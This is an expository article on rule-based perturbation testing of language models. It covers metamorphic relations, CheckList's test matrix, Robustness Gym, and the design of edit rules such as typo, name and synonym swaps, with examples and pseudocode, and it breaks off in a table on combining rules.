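# Rule-based perturbation of language test sets: CheckList and Robustness Gym

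## What rule-based perturbation tests, and where it came from

Rule-based perturbation is a way of testing language models. A tester edits texts from an existing data set by a fixed procedure (an edit rule), runs the model on both versions of each text and checks whether the two answers relate as they should. Typical rules swap two neighbouring letters, replace one city name with another or add a short sentence. The tests catch answers that change after an irrelevant edit or stay the same when they should change.

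Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a testing method of this kind, called CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy*. One of their test items is a tweet to the airline Virgin America that says "I miss the #nerdbird in San Jose". The edit rule replaced "San Jose" with "Denver". The city doesn't affect the feeling the tweet expresses, so a sentiment model, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, should give both versions the same label. The researchers tested five models, three of them commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and at least one labeled the two versions differently.

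Developers usually grade a model by its accuracy on a held-out test set, made up of items kept out of training. This can miss faults because the held-out items normally come from the same source as the training items and share their biases. If most tweets about Denver in the data happened to be complaints, for example, a model could learn to treat the word "Denver" as a sign of a complaint, and this habit would raise its test score. Accuracy also combines thousands of answers into one number, which doesn't show where the errors lie. Scoring each type of item separately helps, but it can still miss faults. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the movie-review test sentences that contained a negation, yet both often went wrong on simple negated sentences that Ribeiro and colleagues wrote to test them.

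Testers also need to compare the result on each edited item with the result on its original, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *perturber*, a software library of text edits, Tran (2026) describes a rule that swaps easily confused words in multiple-choice questions. The rule changed around fifty of each model's answers but had almost no net effect on accuracy, because it broke some items and accidentally repaired others.

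### Testing without knowing the right answer

Comparing a program's outputs with each other is an old idea in software engineering. Much software testing is black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and examines outputs without looking inside the program. This requires a way to tell whether an output is correct, called a test oracle, which engineers often don't have.

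Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but in a large network it is hard to check that no shorter one does. They therefore ran the program again on inputs derived from the first. If the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from c to a equals the shortest distance from a to c, and it also equals the sum of the two legs through any point on the path. In their example, a program with one faulty line gave 34 as the distance from c to a, and running the return trip and the two legs exposed the fault.

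A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. For two inputs it has this form:

if R_in(x1, x2), then R_out(f(x1), f(x2))

Here f is the program or model, R_in is a relation between the inputs, and R_out is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For a program that squares numbers, R_in could be "x2 = −x1" and R_out could be "the outputs are equal", since x and −x have the same square. If the program returns 151.29 for 12.3 and 151.92 for −12.3, the tester knows it has a bug without working out the square of 12.3.

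The output relation R_out does not have to be equality. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) use the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. On Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In an example from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, the input relation R_in is "x2 is a paraphrase of x1" and the output relation R_out is "the answers are equal". A GPT-4 model answered "neutral" for one input and "entailment" for its paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

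Such a test needs no labels, the correct answers that people supply for an ordinary test, because the tester compares two of the model's answers with each other. Any text will do if the rule applies to it. CheckList, for example, used airline tweets that had no sentiment labels.

A broken relation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. An intact relation does not show that either answer is right. For example, a program that is meant to square x but returns its absolute value gives the same output for x and −x, as it should, yet is wrong for almost every x. With language, the relation itself is also less certain. We can prove that x and −x have the same square, but we can only assume that a given edit has produced a true paraphrase. If that assumption is false, the model may have been right to change its answer. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations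 by hand and found that only about 60% were genuine. For text, then, most of the risk is that the edit does not meet the relation's condition.

### Three types of test

CheckList has three test types. Two are metamorphic relations, and the third is the minimum functionality test (MFT), a set of simple labelled examples that checks one basic skill, much as a unit test checks one function. For instance, a sentiment model should label "I didn't love the food" negative. Unlike the other two types, an MFT needs labels and doesn't edit existing text. Labelling takes little work because the tester writes one sentence pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing being described, chooses the label once, and fills the slots from word lists.

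An invariance test (INV) edits an input and expects the answer to stay the same, as with San Jose and Denver. A directional expectation test (DIR) edits an input and expects the answer to change, or not to change, in a stated direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive. The test doesn't require it to become more negative, because a furious tweet may already be rated as negative as possible. A DIR can also name the answer it expects. For example, if two questions both ask for the population of England and the rule changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, a model that detects duplicate questions should now label them as not duplicates.

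An INV depends on a label-preserving edit, one that leaves the correct answer to the task unchanged even if it changes the meaning of the text. The Denver tweet, for example, differs in meaning from the San Jose tweet but has the same sentiment. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced a method that relies on such edits. In one example, a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to a passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks. The question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was still John Elway, but the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

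An edit that preserves the meaning nearly always preserves the label, except where the task concerns the wording itself, such as finding spelling mistakes. Whether any other edit preserves the label depends on the task. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) point out that Jia and Liang's added sentences could change the label in natural language inference, because they can alter the relation between premise and hypothesis. They instead appended statements that are always true, such as "and true is true". In logic, "p and true" is equivalent to p, so the label stays the same.

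### Fixed rules, adversarial search and rewriting by a model

In rule-based perturbation, the tester applies a fixed rule, perhaps at a randomly chosen spot, and keeps the result regardless of how the model under test responds. An adversarial search instead uses the model's answers to choose edits. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software framework for such attacks, divides the process into parts: a transformation proposes edits, constraints reject those that stray too far from the original, and a search method queries the model until some edit achieves the goal, usually a wrong answer. One attack changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT sentiment classifier went from 99% sure the text was positive to 100% sure it was negative.

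Jia and Liang's results show how much the search matters. Four reading-comprehension models averaged about 76 on the original items, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. Adding one distracting sentence, picked at random from those that human checkers had approved, lowered the average to about 43. Trying up to five approved sentences and keeping the most damaging one lowered it to 31, and a word-by-word search that could insert gibberish lowered it to 7. Human readers' scores also fell, from 92.6 on the original items to 89.2 with the random sentence and 79.5 with the worst of up to five. Jia and Liang attribute much of that last drop to ordinary mistakes, since one of five groups of readers is likely to make a mistake anyway.

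A successful search shows that some damaging edit exists within the space searched. A fixed rule gives an estimate of how often one kind of change does damage, and it can be used to test every model on the same edited items. Testing a spam filter against a spammer who probes it for weak spots requires a search, but a rule is the better guide to how a model handles ordinary typing errors.

A third way is to have a language model rewrite the test items. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a Llama model replace words with synonyms throughout MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and tested 23 models on the result. Accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points on average, against 1.64 points when the rewriting changed only the sentence structure. The edits read more naturally than most rule-based ones would, but the tester has less control over them. In one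 psychology question about Abraham Maslow, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions told the rewriting model to keep specialist terms. Anyone who learned the theory under its usual name would find the new item harder, and an unknown part of the drop in accuracy may come from edits like this one.

Rule-based and model-backed rewrites also differ in reproducibility. Tran's library guarantees that a rule will return identical text for the same input and random seed, but excludes its sixteen model-backed rewrites from that guarantee. A tester can make the test repeatable by saving and reusing the rewritten items, but that does not make it any clearer what the rewriting changed. The boundary between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp, because CheckList's software uses a language model to suggest words for a slot, and the tester can then prune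 the list.

### From single studies to frameworks

Most of the techniques existed before 2020, each tied to a particular task. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, wrote rules for typing errors. One swapped two adjacent letters inside every word of four or more letters ("noise" to "nosie"), and another replaced one letter per word with a neighbouring key. On German-to-English translation, the swap rule lowered the Nematus system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 34.2 to 3.4. The rule misspells nearly every longer word, so this result is little evidence of how the system handles an occasional typo. But the score also fell to 10.7 when the researchers inserted errors that people had really made.

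Naik and colleagues sorted a sample of a strong inference model's errors by cause, then wrote rules to generate more test items for several of those causes. One rule appended "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which adds a "not" without substantially changing the meaning. This cut the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 39.5%; random guessing would score 33%.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for paraphrases of an item that changed the model's answer, then generalised the successful edits into replacement rules that apply across a data set. One rule, which replaced "?" with "??", made a question-answering model get 3% of its previously correct answers wrong. People still had to check whether the rules preserved meaning. For questions about images, experts accepted on average fewer than nine of twenty proposed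 rules.

CheckList, which shares its lead author with that work, is above all a method for thinking up tests. It prompts the tester to go through a list of language skills, such as handling negation or names, and to try each test type on each skill; accompanying software then produces the test cases in bulk. Robustness Gym, which Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, presented a year later, is a toolkit. It puts four kinds of evaluation behind one interface, and the researchers illustrate each of them with film reviews:

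- subpopulations, which are existing items that share a property, such as reviews under 50 words;
- transformations, such as replacing words with synonyms;
- attacks, such as adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of reviews because it makes the model misclassify them;
- evaluation sets, either existing ones or newly written items, such as reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

Goel and colleagues classify CheckList as an evaluation set because its users write examples from templates. That category suits the minimum functionality tests (MFTs), but the invariance (INV) and directional expectation (DIR) tests would fit better under transformations.

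Ribeiro and colleagues call CheckList task-agnostic, and Robustness Gym is general in much the same sense: the rules and the types of test carry over from one task to another. The expected answer does not. A single rule, "replace one place name with another", calls for a different expectation each time:

| Task | Where the rule makes the replacement | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a tweet | anywhere in the tweet | unchanged |
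| Are two questions duplicates? | in both questions alike | unchanged |
| Are two questions duplicates? | in only one of two duplicates | now "not duplicates" |
| Reading comprehension | in the passage, where the name is itself the answer | the new name |

The form of a task's input can also make a test impossible to apply. Selecting items by how many words their two texts share makes sense for natural language inference or duplicate-question detection, but it can't be done when each item is a single tweet. A tester who borrows a rule from another task has to work out the expected answer again, and a mistake there will look like a model error in the results.

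## Choosing what to test with the CheckList matrix

The three test types are ways of testing a skill, and the tester still has to decide which skills to test. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore lay CheckList out as a grid, which they call a matrix. Each row is a skill, which they call a capability, and each column is one of the test types. Here is part of their matrix for Google's sentiment service, with the share of test cases it failed:

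| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities (people, places, organisations) | 0.0% | 20.8% | n/a |
| Negation | 76.4% | n/a | n/a |

Testing a capability with only one column of the matrix can miss failures. On named entities, Google's service passed all the simple examples in the MFT, but its prediction changed on 20.8% of tweets when the researchers replaced one location with another.

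The tests in a single cell can give widely different results. Google's service failed on 39.6% of sentences that negate something neutral ("This aircraft is not private") and 54.2% of those that negate something negative ("The food is not poor"). When neutral words separated the negation from a positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", it failed every time. If a tester wrote only one of these tests, their view of how well the service handles negation would depend heavily on which one they chose.

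### Ten capabilities to start from

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities. The examples below come from their tests of sentiment and duplicate-question models:

| Capability | Example test | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are not duplicates | MFT |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms, categories) | "How can I become more vocal?" and the same question with "outspoken" are duplicates | MFT |
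| Robustness (typos, irrelevant changes) | Adding a random web address to a tweet leaves its sentiment unchanged | INV |
| Named entities | Replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a tweet leaves its sentiment unchanged | INV |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman" is neutral | MFT |
| Temporal order | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | MFT |
| Negation | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | MFT |
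| Coreference (whom a pronoun refers to) | Whether "he would reject her" and whether "she would reject him" are different questions | MFT |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are duplicates | MFT |
| Logic (consistency between answers) | Swapping the order of the two questions leaves the answer unchanged | INV |

The rows of the matrix overlap, so including a test matters more than which row it goes in. For example, the CheckList paper lists the pair "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?" under negation, but the pair tests antonyms just as much.

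The CheckList paper offers its list of capabilities as a starting point and asks testers to add others for their own task. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues did this for a system that detects offensive content in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (2021). They kept negation and robustness and added rows such as violence, unsafe content (for example, where to buy medication without a prescription) and sexually suggestive content.

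General-purpose language models have far more skills to list. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) proposes a taxonomy that developers can use to find skills that a set of benchmarks misses and skills that several of them measure. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) lists capabilities for particular applications and points out that some can't be tested alone. For example, how well a chatbot answers from documents depends on which documents the search step finds, so a fair comparison of two models has to give both the same documents.

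### Which cells to fill by editing

Testers usually write the examples for an MFT from scratch, which suits skills that are rarely isolated in real data. A film review containing "not" often has other clues to its sentiment, so a model can label it correctly without handling the "not". "The food is not poor" has no such clues. However, new examples take time to write and include only the wordings the tester thinks of. An edit rule is harder to write, but it applies to thousands of real texts. Edit rules work best for testing robustness and named entities, because a typo can be added to almost any text and many texts contain a name.

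How much editing is possible also depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues list eighteen of their tests for reading comprehension, of which sixteen are MFTs and two are INVs that check robustness.

Some skills can be tested with both approaches. To test synonyms, the researchers wrote simple pairs of duplicate questions and also replaced words with synonyms in real pairs. RoBERTa failed 39.2% of the written pairs and 12.7% of the edited ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first measures wrong answers and the second measures only changed answers.

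Ribeiro and colleagues ask for all three test types only "when possible", and three of the nine cells in the Google example are empty. They don't explain each gap, but replacing one city with another probably has no DIR because the change shouldn't push a tweet's sentiment in either direction. Inserting "not" probably has no INV because it often changes the sentiment. It probably has no DIR either because the direction of the change depends on the negated word ("not awful" is better than "awful", but "not great" is worse than "great"), and the rule would have to tell these cases apart.

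A cell that is empty for one task may have a good test on another. The questions about England and Turkey fill the DIR cell for named entities, and Naik and colleagues' "and false is not true" works as an INV test for negation. So an empty cell can mean either that no sound test exists or that nobody has thought of one, and testers should note which they think is the case.

### A worked example: sorting complaints by urgency

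Suppose an energy supplier uses a model to sort customer complaints into high, medium and low urgency. The tester first needs a written definition of each label, because the expected answers follow from it. Bhatt and colleagues also began this way, by giving their test writers a document that defined each category of offensive content. In this invented example, a complaint is high if it describes a present danger or a home that has no heat or power now. It is medium if the customer may have lost money, and low otherwise. The matrix might then look like this:

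| Capability | MFT | INV: urgency stays the same | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "I can smell gas" is high | Replace "hallway" with "landing" | Append "I can also smell gas": must be high |
| Taxonomy | "Our radiators are stone cold" is high | Replace "bill" with "invoice" | |
| Robustness | | Swap two adjacent letters in one word | |
| Named entities | | Replace one street name with another | |
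| Fairness | | Replace "I am Polish" with "I am Welsh" | |
| Temporal order | "The power was off, but it is back now" is low | | Append "Everything is working again now": must not become more urgent |
| Negation | "There is no gas leak, but the engineer was late" is low | | |
| Coreference | "The boiler and the doorbell are old. The latter has broken" is low | | |
| Semantic roles | "Is my power off? No, I just want a copy of my bill" is low | | |
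| Logic | | Reverse the order of two separate complaints in one message | Add a low complaint to a high one: must stay high |
| Tone (added for this task) | "Sorry to bother you, but the meter is on fire" is high | Append "This is a disgrace!" | |

The supplier can run most of the INV and DIR tests on its stored complaints, but someone has to write the MFTs. Robustness has no MFT here because the letter-swapping rule tests the same thing with less work.

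The definition of urgency also limits which edits are suitable. Changing "I am Polish" to "I am Welsh" should not affect urgency, but changing "I am 30" to "I am 85" might if the supplier gives priority to elderly customers without heating. The street rule needs a similar check, since a list that mixes homes with hospitals could change the urgency.

If the supplier has other models, the same edits call for different expectations:

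- A new street name leaves the urgency unchanged, but a model that sends each complaint to the nearest depot should now choose the depot for the new street. The INV becomes a DIR.
- "This is a disgrace!" also leaves the urgency unchanged, but a sentiment model should not rate the longer complaint as more positive. Again the INV becomes a DIR.
- "Everything is working again now" should not raise the urgency, but a model that sorts complaints by topic should give the same answer as before. The DIR becomes an INV.

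### Evidence that the matrix helps

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a controlled study with 18 practitioners, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group of six received no guidance. A second group received short descriptions of the ten capabilities. A third also received CheckList's software for filling in sentence patterns, or templates. The averages per person were:

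| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants rated severity from 1 (not a bug) through 3 (a bug worth investigating and fixing) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production). Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Participants without guidance tested only robustness, vocabulary, taxonomy and, in a few instances, semantic roles. Templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but added only 0.7 bugs per person, too small a difference to mean much with six people per group.

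The results call for caution because the groups were small and participants rated the bugs they had found, although a new rater who had written none of the tests arrived at nearly the same totals. Because the comparison group had no guidance, the study also can't show that these ten capabilities work better than another list. The researchers asked only for MFTs because time was short, so the study provides no direct evidence that the matrix helps people think of edit rules.

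Microsoft's sentiment-analysis team already tested its service on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis, and it had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In a CheckList session of about five hours, the team proposed roughly 30 tests covering all the capabilities. Half were MFTs, and the rest were split about equally between INVs and DIRs. The researchers helped the team implement about 20 of the tests before time ran out.

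Some of the team's ideas were new to the researchers, such as hashtags that carry sentiment ("#IHateYou") and implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team also proposed new capabilities to test, including handling texts of different lengths, and found many previously unknown bugs, which it planned to fix. But the session had no comparison group, and the researchers did not report how many bugs came from each type of test. The team might have found many of the same bugs in five hours of concentrated work with expert help, even without a matrix.

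### Who thinks of the tests

Even with a good list, the results depend on who fills it in. Bhatt and colleagues had five people write separate sets of templates from the same guidelines. The same model failed 20% of the cases from one person's set and 38% from another's. One person wrote nothing for unsafe content. The work was also slow, with five to seven templates taking an hour and a full set taking between half a day and two days. The writers found it hard to start from nothing.

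In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six researchers in algorithmic harms look for failures in a sentiment model. The six mainly used two strategies: starting from what they already knew about language models or the task, such as that models handle negation badly, and guessing the cause of a failure, then testing the guess. For example, after the model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive, one expert suspected that it would misread any sentence that begins well and ends badly. A matrix supports the first strategy more than the second, because the tester chooses its rows before seeing any failures.

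Robustness Gym also gives advice on what to evaluate next, and several later tools use a language model to suggest ideas. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Weaver, which helps testers choose the rows of the matrix. The tester enters a topic, and a language model lists related concepts, such as "spreading misinformation" for online toxicity. Twenty graduate students used the tool while testing how well ChatGPT judged whether a text supports or opposes feminism or action on climate change. With Weaver, they listed 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more distinct groups, but they found about eleven failing tests per session with or without it. The researchers expect the extra concepts to be more useful in longer sessions, but they did not test this. Weaver's users also rarely considered some concepts that people working without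 it did explore, such as women in science and engineering.

Language models can also suggest the test cases. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, by Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), introduced AdaTest, which starts from a few examples on a topic. A language model writes many similar ones, the software runs them on the model under test, and the tester reviews those most likely to be failures. The language model then uses the examples the tester keeps to write the next round. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList. In a separate comparison, 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many as they did by typing their own examples into an interactive tool.

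AdaTest also exposed gaps in cells that testers had already filled. One team had used CheckList to check that its model for spotting tasks in emails gave the same answer when a name changed, but had not thought of replacing the name with a pronoun. With AdaTest, the team found that the model failed when "Karen will implement the feature" became "I will implement the feature". Because AdaTest is a kind of adversarial search, the number of failures it finds doesn't estimate how often the model fails on ordinary text. Ribeiro and Lundberg still recommend CheckList for listing the capabilities and edits to test.

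Rastogi and colleagues extended AdaTest so that testers could ask for examples in plain language. They also added a "Not sure" button, which testers used for sentences such as "She is an illegal immigrant", where they couldn't decide what sentiment the model should report. Such cases reveal gaps in the task definition, which the tester needs to fill before treating any answer as a failure.

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) left more of the work to the language model. It had a Llama model write 100,000 sentences, then selected the 10,000 on which Llama and the sentiment model under test disagreed most. People looked for patterns in these and turned them into twelve groups of templates. One pattern was a change of mind, as in "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A RoBERTa model that scored 92.4% on a standard benchmark got only about 10% of the change-of-mind sentences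 right. This method can find patterns that no list contains, but it is likely to miss faults that both models share.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, had language models write the templates as well, and checked the labels by a vote among several models. The tests detected errors at an average rate of 30.89% for sentiment and 34.58% for judging whether two texts mean the same thing. Wrong labels can also raise this rate, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better tests. The vote won't catch a wrong label if most of the models make the same mistake.

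None of these tools determines when to stop testing. Bhatt and colleagues note that people can keep writing templates indefinitely, and that a round without new bugs doesn't prove that none remain. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a duplicate-question model that AdaTest users had repaired on six concepts until new failures became hard to find. Testing it with a different tool, CoDev, quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug in each concept. Testers therefore need another stopping rule, such as a fixed amount of time for each cell.

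## Writing the edit rules

To turn an INV or DIR cell of the matrix into a test, the tester writes a rule that can edit thousands of texts without supervision. The rule has to check whether it applies to a text before changing it. The software guide *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that replaces "John" with "Luke" and "Mark". It looks for "John" as a whole word, so "Johnson" doesn't become "Lukeson". If the word is missing, as in "Mary is a woman", the rule returns nothing and the software leaves that text out of the test.

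A rule can work as intended and still be wrong for the task. For example, a rule that swaps names can change "John is an apostle" to "Luke is an apostle". Luke was not one of the twelve apostles, so the edit makes a true sentence false. That doesn't matter in a test of sentiment, but a fact-checking model would be right to change its answer.

### Simple edits

An adjacent-letter swap imitates a typing error. The rule picks a random position in the text and swaps the character there with the next one, so "no thanks" might become "no thakns". This basic version needs no word list or other resource. If the two letters are the same, as in the middle of "feel", the edited text is identical to the original, so the model can't fail and the failure rate comes out too low. The swap can also produce a different word, as when "united" becomes "untied", or when "no thanks" becomes "on thanks", which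 is no longer a refusal. A better rule swaps only letters that differ and rejects any swap that produces a dictionary word.

A contraction rule replaces full forms with short ones from a list of pairs, and an expansion rule does the reverse. CRFM, the Stanford centre behind the HELM evaluation suite, gives the example "She is a doctor, and I am a student", which becomes "She's a doctor, and I'm a student". Search and replace fails where English doesn't allow the short form. For example, it would turn "Yes, I am" into "Yes, I'm". Expansion is riskier because "'s" stands for "is" in "she's late", for "has" in "she's left" and for possession in "the pilot's hat". Limiting the list to forms with one reading, such as "don't", avoids most of these errors, but "Don't you fly to Rome?" would still become "Do not you fly to Rome?"

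Adding a random link or user handle to a tweet checks whether the model ignores irrelevant material. The rule generates a short string of letters and digits and puts "@" or the start of a web address in front. For example, "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme." becomes "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme. @pi9QDK". The rule needs only a random string generator. However, the added text is relevant to some tasks, since a spam filter may be right to treat an unknown link as evidence of spam.

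Adding an irrelevant sentence works in much the same way, but the rule draws from a pool of sentences. Cho and colleagues took their sentences from a website that generates them at random. "The crew were kind." might become "The crew were kind. The library opens at nine." The usual fault is that the added sentence is relevant. If a passage describes a museum and the question is "When does the building open?", the sentence about the library creates a second possible answer. The rule can reject any sentence that shares a name, a number or a main word with the item, but this would miss the library example. For sentiment, the tester should also remove sentences that express a feeling.

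### Swapping names and places

A rule that swaps names needs a list of replacements and an entity tagger, software that marks the names in a text and labels each one as a person, place, organisation and so on. In one of CheckList's tweets, "Sharon was your saviour" became "Erin was your saviour". If the rule had picked "David" instead, any later "she" in the tweet would no longer fit, so the list should record which names are usually male or female.

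The list also limits what the test can show. CheckList's names come from Wikidata, a public database, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that this favours names that appear on Wikipedia. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2023), which describes a large open collection of edit rules, compares CheckList's names with its own list of 42,812 names from 141 countries. Of the names on both lists, 34.0% are popular in the United States and 0.4% in India. A model could pass CheckList's name test and still treat Indian names differently from American ones.

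The place-name swap shows all the parts of a rule together:

```
swap_place(text, item_id, base_seed):
    seed      = stable_hash(base_seed, item_id)
    generator = new_random_generator(seed)

    spans = parts of text that the tagger labels PLACE
            with confidence of at least 0.7
            and that appear in CITIES or COUNTRIES
    if spans is empty:
        return NOT_APPLICABLE

    old  = generator.choose(names in spans)
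    pool = CITIES if old is in CITIES, else COUNTRIES
    new  = generator.choose(pool without the names in spans)

    edited = text with new in place of every span that reads old
    return edited, log(item_id, seed, old, new,
                       versions of the rule, tagger and lists)
```

The 0.7 threshold is the default in TextAttack's location rule. Replacing a city with another city keeps sentences such as "Landed in Denver" natural. The seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so anyone who reruns the rule with the same seed, tagger and lists gets the same text. Because each item has its own seed, removing one item from the data set does not change the edits to the others.

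The table below shows how the rule handles some difficult texts. The middle column gives the result of a cruder rule that searches for any name on its lists. The last column gives the result if the tagger labels the text correctly.

| Original item | Search and replace | Rule with a tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan lost my bag | Peru lost my bag | Not applicable (a person) |
| Turkey was dry, service was slow | Norway was dry, service was slow | Not applicable (food) |
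| The Boston Globe hates this airline | The Denver Globe hates this airline | Not applicable (a newspaper) |
| Stuck in Paris, Texas | Stuck in Oslo, Texas | Stuck in Oslo, Texas |
| Denver, the Mile High City, let me down | Austin, the Mile High City, let me down | Austin, the Mile High City, let me down |

The tagger prevents the first three errors but not the last two. In those, it correctly labels the name as a place, but the rest of the text still describes the old place after the swap. The tester can skip any place followed by a comma and another place, but no simple condition catches "the Mile High City". These edits do no harm in a sentiment test, but they would matter if the model had to work out where the customer was.

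Similarly, one of NL-Augmenter's rules replaces well-known cities with obscure ones. Its example changes "Dallas" to "Viera West" in a sentence about a founding team of the National Football League. The edit changes what the sentence states, but the rule is meant to test whether a model can recognise place names, and "Viera West" is still a place name.

Taggers also make mistakes, especially on tweets with missing capitals. A higher confidence threshold removes more of these mistakes but also removes texts that are hard to tag. These texts may be hard for the model under test too, so a strict threshold can make the model look more robust than it is.

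### Replacing words in context

A neutral-word rule replaces a word that carries no sentiment, such as "the" or "that". Ribeiro and colleagues generated the replacements with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For example, "the nightmare continues" became "our nightmare continues". A replacement can fit the sentence and still change its sentiment, as when "the delay" becomes "no delay", so the tester needs a list of forbidden replacements that includes negations and emotional words.

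Synonym rules usually start from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They look up a word and replace it with another from one of its groups. WordNet alone doesn't identify which meaning the writer intended. For "book", it lists "reserve" but also "volume" and "ledger", so "I need to book a flight" could become "I need to ledger a flight". NL-Augmenter's rule for linking words, which draws on a different resource, has the same problem. It changed "since July" to "inasmuch as July", a substitution that works only when "since" means "because".

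A masked language model can suggest words that fit a sentence but change its meaning. When Ribeiro and colleagues used one to find replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie", the first five suggestions were "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". Only "great" is close in meaning to "good".

CheckList finds synonyms by taking candidates from WordNet and using RoBERTa to remove those that are unlikely in the sentence. For "I need to book a flight", this should remove "volume" and "ledger" and keep "reserve". The method still fails when a word fits the sentence but matches the wrong meaning. WordNet lists "odd" as a synonym of "funny", and "The film was odd" is a likely sentence, but it isn't praise like "The film was funny". The rule can also make an edit too small to test much. In one CheckList example, the synonym for "organized" is "organised".

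### Templates

The tester can fill in templates instead of editing real texts. CheckList's software turns a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" into one sentence for every combination of words in the three lists, so three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences. RoBERTa can help fill the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", it produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative verbs.

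Templates let the tester write sentences that differ in exactly one word, a clean comparison that real texts would rarely provide. Ribeiro and colleagues tested reading comprehension with the passage "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is" and the question "Who is a {PROF}?" When the profession was "doctor" and the first person was a man and the second a woman, BERT wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

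Template sentences are less realistic. All 60 share one structure, and few customers write that way. Words that suit one slot may also clash with words in another. The CheckList paper's examples include "It isn't a lousy customer service", which is not correct English. An edited tweet keeps the spelling, slang and confusion of the original, but the tester has less control over what else it contains.

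### The expectation depends on the task

The expected answer depends on the task and on which part of the item the rule changed. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed "Hillary Clinton" to "Nicole Perez" in both questions of a pair, the model's answer should have stayed the same. When they changed "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in only one question, the answer should have been "not duplicates".

The first test therefore requires the name to appear in both questions, while the second requires the replacement to refer to something else. A country list that contains both "Burma" and "Myanmar" could produce two questions that still mean the same thing, and the test would then count a correct answer as a failure.

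Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks from 44 papers and recorded the expected output for each. The expected effect of an edit often differs between tasks. Changing the tense should leave the sentiment of a text unchanged, but it should change the answer to a question. Putting a question in capitals should not affect the answer, but capitals in a review should make its sentiment stronger. In translation, replacing one name with another should change only the name. When an item had two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, they treated editing the first, the second and both as three separate tests.

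Storing the rule and the expectation separately is safest. In CheckList's software, the tester passes the edited texts to the test along with a function that checks the answers. The same typing-error rule can then serve many tasks, each with its own expectation.

### Combining rules

Two rules can give different texts when the tester applies them in a different order. Take "Stuck in Denver again", a place rule that always replaces "Denver" with "Boston", and a typing-error rule that swaps the second and third letters of the third word:

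| Order | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Place, then typing error | Stuck in Boston again | Stuck in Bsoton again |
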